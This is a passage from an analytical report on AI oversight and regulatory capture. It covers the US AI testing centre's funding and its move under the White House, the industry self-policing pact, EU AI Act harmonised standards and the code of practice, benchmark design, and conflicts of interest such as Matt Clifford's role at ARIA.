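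Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" part in the framework. If it does, the centre could take on more work but be able to disclose less.

### The September pact

On 29 September Trump signed an agreement at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Under its main terms, each company is to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

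Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it allows that these steps might one day become law. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it and said he would consult the industry before naming someone in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

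An outside audit is more than many industries accept voluntarily, and a board committee that has read a bad report would struggle to claim ignorance after an accident. The audits' value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. If each company hires its own, the pact will recreate the arrangement under which Gujarat's auditors reported only about a third of violations. Under the reported terms, the centre has no part in checking the auditors' work, although it has tested models from several of the companies.

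The pact suits the companies, which would otherwise have faced growing demands for binding rules. They probably influenced it, but the administration had opposed regulation since taking office and may not have needed much persuading. Amodei sounded less satisfied than Trump. He said at the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them.

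### Reporting to the White House

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

A week later, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House's involvement began around the time Burns was removed, well before the executive order.

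On 8 November the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts could describe the same change at different stages. Both rely on unnamed people, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please technology companies. No one has identified a finding that it changed, but an informal reporting line would make this hard to detect, because a conversation about whether a result is "ready" may leave no record. Staff may also start to anticipate what their new superiors want. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency needed a reward to report honestly. The centre's staff have instead seen one director leave within days and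 their published work cut back.

Critics tend to underrate the case for the new arrangement. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. The export restrictions support this, since the centre tested Anthropic's model and hardly anyone in power seems to have used the result. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

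Britain's experience also gives some support for keeping a testing body close to the head of government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's November letter to him led to public commitments within days. But AISI still publishes test results under its own name, and Burnham chose to have the letter published. The American centre's staff may get the president's attention in much the same way, but Congress and the public will have fewer ways to check what they tell him.

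### How much money, and how many people

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million, and AISI's at almost six times that. The two estimates of the centre's budget differ because of a loan. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million a year.

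The two comparisons with Britain are therefore consistent, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. The loan period ended with the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September, so $10 million may be the better guide to the centre's position in November, depending on what Congress provides for 2027.

| Annual amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
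| $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | Level in the AI Security and Innovation Act |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress's estimate for a limited centre |
| $27 million | President's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress's estimate for a centre able to do all its assigned work |

AISI has more than three times the centre's staff, according to Transformer, which gives no headcount for either. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year and adds roughly 30% for other overheads, contractors and computing power. As a rough guess, the American centre could therefore employ about 22 people on $10 million, 33 on $15 million or 44 on $20 million. The actual number could be higher if some staff cost less or other agencies lend people.

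AISI has almost six times the money and over three times the staff, so it has up to nearly twice as much to spend per person. This matters for expensive projects such as Zero Energy.

The centre is small, but its work on ChatGPT Agent showed that it has not been short of talent. Its small staff is more likely to limit how many dangers it can study at once, and the Associated Press reports that people have been leaving. The Institute for Progress thinks that even with a $26 million budget, the centre could do only basic evaluations and would have to neglect many secondary tasks. The institute's larger estimate deserves some caution, because the institute was arguing for a bigger budget and based its staffing figures partly on AISI's.

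The administration requested nearly three times as much funding for the centre for 2027 as Congress had provided for 2026. It drew up the request before Mythos Preview appeared and before most of the year's interventions, but the size of the request suggests that it did not want to get rid of the centre. In Transformer's judgement, the White House has sidelined the centre without threatening its existence.

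### A law for the centre

No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, so an administration can rename it, reorganise it or give its work to another body. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in the last week of June, would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending rule allowed. Lawmakers wanted more, but the rule prevented them from formally introducing amendments to provide it. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

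The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and some lawmakers worry this could conflict with safety testing. They have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives. Energy has secure laboratories and supercomputers, War knows more about military uses, and State knows more about diplomacy. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private verifiers. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July, and it had lost most of its Democratic support over a clause overriding state AI laws.

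Transformer expects the smaller bill to give the centre some protection from political influence and stability, which could help it recruit. An administration would find it harder to dissolve a centre that Congress had created. But legal status alone would not have kept Burns in his job or the assessments public. For that, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings, except for classified material. It would also have to decide whether developers must hand over their models, since the bill leaves testing voluntary.

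## Who writes the technical standards

American standards for AI are voluntary, but a company that follows an official European one is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Membership lists, successive drafts and lists of signatories are the best evidence of who shaped these texts and what they changed.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. It leaves most of the detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission described how these gain legal effect in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

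1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023, and it revised the request in 2025.
2. A committee of experts writes a draft.
3. The public can comment on the draft, and national standards bodies then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

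The presumption of compliance takes effect only then. National governments and the European Parliament can still object. A company may prove its compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and uncertainty.

Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as whether a toy would catch fire. According to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubts that the standards will answer the political questions this raises, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

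### Inside the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write their AI standards. Experts in its five working groups draft the texts, speaking for themselves or their employers. The national standards bodies hold the votes, and each first agrees on a position in its own national committee.

A large company has an advantage in writing standards because it can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an unnamed expert who saw people from seven countries express very similar opinions and then learned that they all had the same line manager.

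Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions can take part but cannot vote. The EU gives them about €4.2 million a year in total for all their standards work. Their participation is a modest version of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal to include a public interest group in the discussions. The Commission also sends non-voting observers. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 in February 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how companies and governments apply the Act.

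### Two counts that seem to disagree

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
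| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines companies and consultancies. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, while most European companies had one.

The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It put the membership at more than 200. If the number was 200, companies and consultancies could together have made up 39% to 68% of the members, depending on who the missing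 57 people were.

JTC 21 then surveyed its own experts in March 2025. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The apparent difference from the campaign group's count may be because the committee changed or some members did not answer. The two counts could also agree if the survey treated consultants as independents, since doing the same with the campaign group's data would put 62% of members outside industry.

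Whether a consultant should be counted as industry depends on who is paying, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. The Commission could not tell which consultants to count as industry either. It told the Ombudsman that the membership list it can see gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer.

National committees show a similar pattern. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

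### The standard that industry wanted

Even a perfect count would show only who could have influenced the text. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. Which group has a majority of members therefore matters less than who those few writers are and whether anyone can reject what they write.

One dispute was over quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for building and maintaining their products properly. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it, according to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also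 the European editor.

The main problem was the word "risk", which means risk to the organisation in ISO/IEC 42001 but risk to people's health, safety and rights in the AI Act. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit. The same expert said that nobody had challenged this definition until the work reached JTC 21. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted European law and replacing the rest. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

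The Commission prevailed on the definition even though the companies had more people, experience and an existing text. It could refuse to recognise the standard, and it had staff who understood why the definition mattered. The companies may still have won many smaller points, since the agreement let JTC 21 keep any international wording that fitted. The working group responsible also had a convenor from the small-business organisation, and the consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

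Outsiders cannot easily trace the smaller changes. The committee's minutes, agendas and membership are not public, as the Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public may see finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this right does not extend to drafts and minutes.

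The campaign group had complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It said the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the process more open. The Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct, so the decision neither confirms nor refutes the claim that large companies dominate the drafting.

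The Commission relies on its own staff for that review. It has often hired outside consultants to assess standards, and it used Ernst & Young, which also had people on JTC 21, for earlier standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the draft AI standards and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

### The standards at the end of 2026

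EN 18286, the replacement for ISO/IEC 42001, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

Other standards are further behind. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for public comment in May 2026 and lists January 2027 as its publication date. A draft on keeping logs and technical records also reached the comment stage in 2026. The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025.

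The preamble to the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cites the late standards as a reason for delaying the law's full application. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. They will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had caused delays on purpose. That would be hard to prove, because honest disagreement causes delays too. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, reported in 2024 that experts were struggling to agree even on which standards to write.

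### A code of practice for frontier models

The standards the Commission has requested cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. For frontier models, the EU has used a code of practice. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties, and those that refuse have to show this some other way.

The AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on reducing risks. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright.

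Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory expected developers to do most of the work there, but the chairs and their deputies wrote the text. Developers therefore had privileged access to the chairs but did not control the drafting.

The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025. Several safety provisions changed on the way:

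| Provision | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list of systemic risks (December 2024) | Not on the main list, though companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation before release | A separate commitment, with an exception for sufficiently safe models (March 2025) | In an appendix, with exceptions for models similar to safe ones and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator |
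| Protection for staff who report problems | A separate commitment (March 2025) | Part of a measure on healthy risk culture |

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in March to 10 in July, which overstates the change because much of the content moved elsewhere in the code. But moving a duty can weaken it. A company that punishes a whistleblower has plainly broken a commitment not to retaliate, but it could argue at length about whether its risk culture is healthy.

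Developers had an interest in a shorter list of risks. Moving discrimination also has a reasonable legal basis, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and even simple software can discriminate. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator will suit developers, but few qualified evaluators exist, and without the exception a company could have been unable to release a model through no fault of its own.

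Developers did not get everything they might have wanted. Harmful manipulation stayed on the main list even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its safety framework three months earlier. Outside evaluation was also kept in some form. The changes look more like ordinary compromise than capture, at least by Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires proof of intent. The companies' comments on each draft, together with the chairs' reasons for accepting or rejecting them, would be much better evidence than the drafts alone.

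More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so its main objections were evidently to the other chapters. The list of signatories is poor evidence of the code's strength, since a company might sign a demanding code to please regulators or because it already did most of what the code required.

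The final wording also left plenty to interpret. One commitment requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk and to give those people appropriate resources. In October 2026, more than a year after the code was finished, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of that commitment alone. Where the wording is vague, developers and the regulator will have to argue over its meaning later, and the AI Office's small staff will need the skill to win those arguments.

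### Two American ways to make a benchmark

The United States has no equivalent of the harmonised standard, but a benchmark that government and industry both use can become a standard in practice. In 2026 NIST and its testing centre took part in two benchmark projects with very different divisions of labour.

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation in July. The platform will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST thus both runs the evaluation and provides the test data. It has long tested face recognition this way, running companies' software on photographs they have never seen. In 2019 it tested 189 programs from 99 developers on more than 18 million government photographs. Many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. An outside researcher would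 have struggled to show this, because hardly anyone else had so many suitable photographs.

Scale did most of the work on DualChem, including organising the questions, running the models and publishing the results. Scale's research lead worked with the centre's staff under a joint research agreement first announced in February 2025. FedScoop does not report whether the government has its own copy of the private questions.

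| | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | DualChem |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the test | NIST | Scale, on a subject the government chose |
| Holds the data | NIST | Scale, perhaps with a government copy |
| Checks the results | NIST grades the models | Scale grades the models; the government interprets the results |

Neither arrangement provides an obvious independent check. If NIST makes a mistake in secret data, a developer may have trouble proving it, and the classified hacking benchmark has the same problem. Scale also has a commercial interest. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a non-voting 49% stake in the company in June 2025. There is no evidence that this affected DualChem.

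The government would still need chemists to check Scale's work. DualChem reports, as one of its main findings, that models usually answer questions even when they recognise that the answer could be misused. They are no more likely to refuse when the risk is high and the benefit low. That finding depends on experts' judgements of how dangerous each question is. If the experts exaggerated the dangers, the models would seem less cautious than they are.

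A basic check would take fairly little work. Suppose that 30 of the 600 questions have a wrong answer or a badly mistaken danger rating. If government chemists examined 60 questions at random, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one faulty one. Gujarat's repeat measurements worked in much the same way. But the chemists could examine all 600 questions without noticing that Scale had left out an important route to a weapon, unless they already knew about that route.

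### How one weak clause affects every test

A mistake in a standard can affect every test that follows it, whereas a mistake in a single test affects one model, and another team can correct it. The standard for car emissions tests, for example, set a fixed pattern of speeds that let Volkswagen's software recognise a test.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of attempts, and a standard requires testers to make ten. Even a perfect tester would have only a 40% chance of seeing the danger, compared with 92% for 50 attempts. In the earlier calculation of what a clean report is worth, a 40% chance of detection leaves a 13% chance of a flaw, close to the weak tester's 14.9%. The ten-attempt requirement would make the able tester's clean report almost as uninformative as the weak tester's, however much the government had spent on hiring.

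An official who had never tested a model might think ten attempts reasonable. Ten attempts would also be cheaper for developers, who could honestly cite the lower cost in defending the number. The choice between "must" and "should" also matters, because only a firm requirement can support the presumption that a company has complied with the AI Act. According to the expert on both committees, technology companies often lobbied successfully to keep international AI standards as recommendations, because requirements cost industry a lot of money.

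The centre's tasks also include working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". In these international negotiations, a skilled American delegate might therefore defend a weak clause because it suits American companies, even if they could have written a stronger one.

Standards work is easier than testing in that it allows more time and outside scrutiny. A tester may have a few days before a release, while EN 18286 took years to draft and many people read it. Anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry, even without belonging to a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Academics and campaigners can therefore help a public body find weak clauses. The body still needs staff who can recognise good objections, but perhaps fewer than it would need to test every model itself.

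### The case for letting industry draft

The best argument for industry drafting is that developers know which measurements are practical, what they cost and where they tend to fail. A standard written without developers might require tests that nobody can run. The Commission told the Ombudsman that applying the strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups to JTC 21 would shut out AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

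Developers could, however, supply much of this knowledge without drafting the standards themselves, as they did for the code of practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed more public alternatives, including "common specifications", which the Commission would issue itself, and a public institute for benchmarking. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

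Speed is a weaker argument. Independent experts finished the code of practice in less than a year, while EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request. The comparison is rough, because the experts did not need national bodies to agree on every clause. But a committee full of companies can be slow, especially when they disagree.

Companies often disagree with each other. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, criticise unequal participation and influence on the committees and warn that compliance costs could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs an AI testing company, so this criticism comes partly from within industry. Large companies may mind those costs less, as Stigler's theory implies. Counting all companies as "industry" hides this conflict.

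Companies are also more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write. This matters most in the United States, where they can ignore a standard they dislike, and less under the AI Act, where a company that rejects the standard still has to meet the legal requirement. European officials can therefore insist on a clause that developers oppose, provided they know enough to tell when the developers' objection is right.

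## Evidence that AI firms influence the bodies that oversee them

Companies also influence policy through private meetings, research grants and job offers. These rarely leave successive drafts to compare, so researchers have interviewed people close to the policy process, counted examples in news reports and analysed the comments that companies send to agencies. These studies show fairly well how AI companies try to influence governments, but they contain little about whether this changed governments' decisions.

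### What experts said in early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three from EU think tanks and one from a British think tank. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

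| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials privately, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and so affect what academics study | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models or release favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for engineers and chief executives | 7 |
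| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how effective it is. The difference between ten and seven means little, given so few interviews and a prepared list to choose from. But nine people described companies withholding information, while only one raised the flood of information that Wagner describes. This supports the idea that officials who oversee AI more often have too little information than too much.

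Most of the interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them thought that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Ball likewise observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. Stigler's theory would predict more such lobbying. Ball adds that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies.

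Most interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured. No rules on general-purpose models were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so there was little to capture. The study is therefore best read as an early account of companies' methods. The use of some of those methods has grown. Four interviewees named donations as important in 2024, and a new political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has since pledged tens of millions of dollars.

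The former staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more and can always produce more figures. But the staffer also said that extra technical staff in congressional offices, whom companies can help pay for, sometimes make the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. This may be because the experts stop unworkable laws or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them, and outsiders would see the same result in either case.

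### Counting examples in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports on that political fund and is the largest later attempt to map corporate influence on AI policy. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles, and concludes that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency.

The total is only a rough measure of companies' influence on regulators. The mechanisms counted include exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair rules and ignoring existing laws, and a company can do all of these without changing a regulator's decision. Two people also labelled each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

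How often lobbying appeared also depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a pool that researchers had gathered on regulation and industry's efforts to frame it. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Neither figure reliably shows how common lobbying is, since much of it happens in private. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

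They also recorded governments repeating industry's arguments, most often about competitiveness. But officials may believe these arguments for their own reasons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 many policymakers, fearing that a rival power will dominate AI, have come to think that dismantling safety rules will make their countries secure. He considers this belief a serious mistake. If he is right about what policymakers believe, some of them would have loosened oversight even without the companies' influence.

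### What companies tell governments, and what they withhold

Written comments allow a more direct test of whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking the method against 101 hand-labelled documents.

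Companies cited fewer sources in their comments than most other groups. Comments of the same length from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as companies' comments did. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university's cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

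Many organisations cited their own work, but 38 of them, about 5% of the commenters in this part of the analysis, made 55% of these citations. Only ten of the 38 were companies, and 13 were civil society groups. Companies citing their own research mostly cited preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, but there were only 117 citations of this kind by companies, and preprints are common in AI research.

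Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their reading is fair, although citations are an imperfect measure of influence. For example, a developer might write, without citing anyone, that a proposed test would take three months and cost $5 million, and an agency that had never run such a test would have no way to check.

The study did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. It cites Alexander Love's research on 854 other federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. A long reply to a company can therefore be a defence against a lawsuit rather than a concession.

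Withholding information is easier to document when someone asks for it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published report left out some confidential passages, and the House of Commons committee on business and technology asked for the full text.

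Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that the omissions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that a company can share information with Parliament and still keep it secret from competitors. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the data, but it was still deciding which facts its overseers could see.

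### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Companies can also influence policy with research that is useful in its own right. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) have the ulterior function of influencing the law. Tran and colleagues summarise the argument as a warning that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

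A government that helps a developer test its models also helps the developer argue that binding rules are unnecessary. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the industry's cooperation on testing with its reaction to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required basic documentation and review of the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American centre in August 2024. Large parts of the industry fought the bill that summer, and the governor vetoed it in September.

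A company's motive for developing a safeguard is poor evidence of whether the safeguard works. AISI could test OpenAI's safeguards by attacking them. An agency without that skill would have to accept the company's claims or dismiss them because of who made them, and it could be wrong either way.

Dickinson, who opposes most new AI laws, expects large technology companies to shape any that are passed because, as in Stigler's theory, they are better organised than the public. Dickinson also notes that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies fully, which is one reason they turn to industry experts. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they do not show that it has happened. The lack of expertise could equally be a reason for governments to hire their own experts, since it is the part of the problem they can most easily reduce.

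### Moving between governments and developers

Such experts are easiest to hire from the companies, and many people also move the other way. Birhane and colleagues found ten examples of such moves in the news articles they read: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, an official still had a stake in a company while in office.

Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, who was France's minister for digital affairs before he joined the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. These examples are fairly good evidence that former officials bring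 companies access, but much weaker evidence that the access changed a law.

Several senior British politicians have also taken jobs in the industry. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, sought the committee's advice about becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI.

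### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford helped build much of Britain's public AI capacity. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* credits him with work on the 2023 AI safety summit and the taskforce that became AISI. He also wrote the government's AI action plan and was the prime minister's AI adviser until 2025. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

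On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. The agency does not oversee Anthropic, but it funds AI research and has a commercial licence with the company, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that Clifford would take no part in matters involving the company and that ARIA's executives made the spending decisions (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

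Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions. Clifford decided to resign two days later. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee then asked the government to publish its assessments and say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

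The science minister answered Onwurah on 18 September. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learnt of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use information from ARIA to help the company. He would now remain as chair until 6 November, under stricter conditions. ARIA and Anthropic could not agree any partnerships during that time, and ARIA had to report every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards.

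McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest in his department. But in his letter he did not explain why they had thought the original safeguards were sufficient, or answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and both ARIA and Anthropic say he had no part in their commercial discussions. Recusal at ARIA could not address the more lasting concern, which is that his new job covers relations with the British government, whose AI policy he helped to write. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that knowledge from such work can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

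### When most of the experts work for the firms

A ban on all moves between AI firms and government would make it harder for government to hire experts. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts are both independent of the industry and willing to stay out of it after a government job.

The earlier calculation of what a clean report is worth illustrates the trade-off in hiring from developers. Suppose a public body that refuses to hire from them finds half of all dangerous flaws, while one that does hire from them can find 90%. The public would be worse off with the second body only if the former developer staff overlooked or explained away more than 44% of what they found. That would be a lot of leniency, although a smaller amount could still mislead people who did not know about it.

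A conflict of interest is easier to manage when it involves a tester's past employer than a future one. A public body can assign a former Anthropic employee to OpenAI's models, though this makes staffing less flexible. But every large developer is a possible future employer, and the patent examiners favoured their future employers. Testers could report any job talks and accept a paid waiting period before joining a company whose models they had tested. A long unpaid wait would probably drive good candidates away.

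The shortage of experts is a better reason for hiring testers from industry than for Clifford's arrangement. Chairing a research funder does not require the rare skill of breaking a model's safeguards, and ARIA did not need its chair to work for Anthropic at the same time. The White House's removal of Collin Burns illustrates the opposite danger, that officials may use a well-qualified person's background at a developer as a reason, or a pretext, to exclude them.

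### How the cases compare with the standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly moving policy away from the public interest. The best-documented cases meet this definition to different degrees.

| Case | Did policy move away from a clear public interest? | Did industry cause it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, early access cut from 90 days to 30 | Yes, less time for testing, though both versions were voluntary | Companies objected, but Trump had his own worries about China | Closest to passing |
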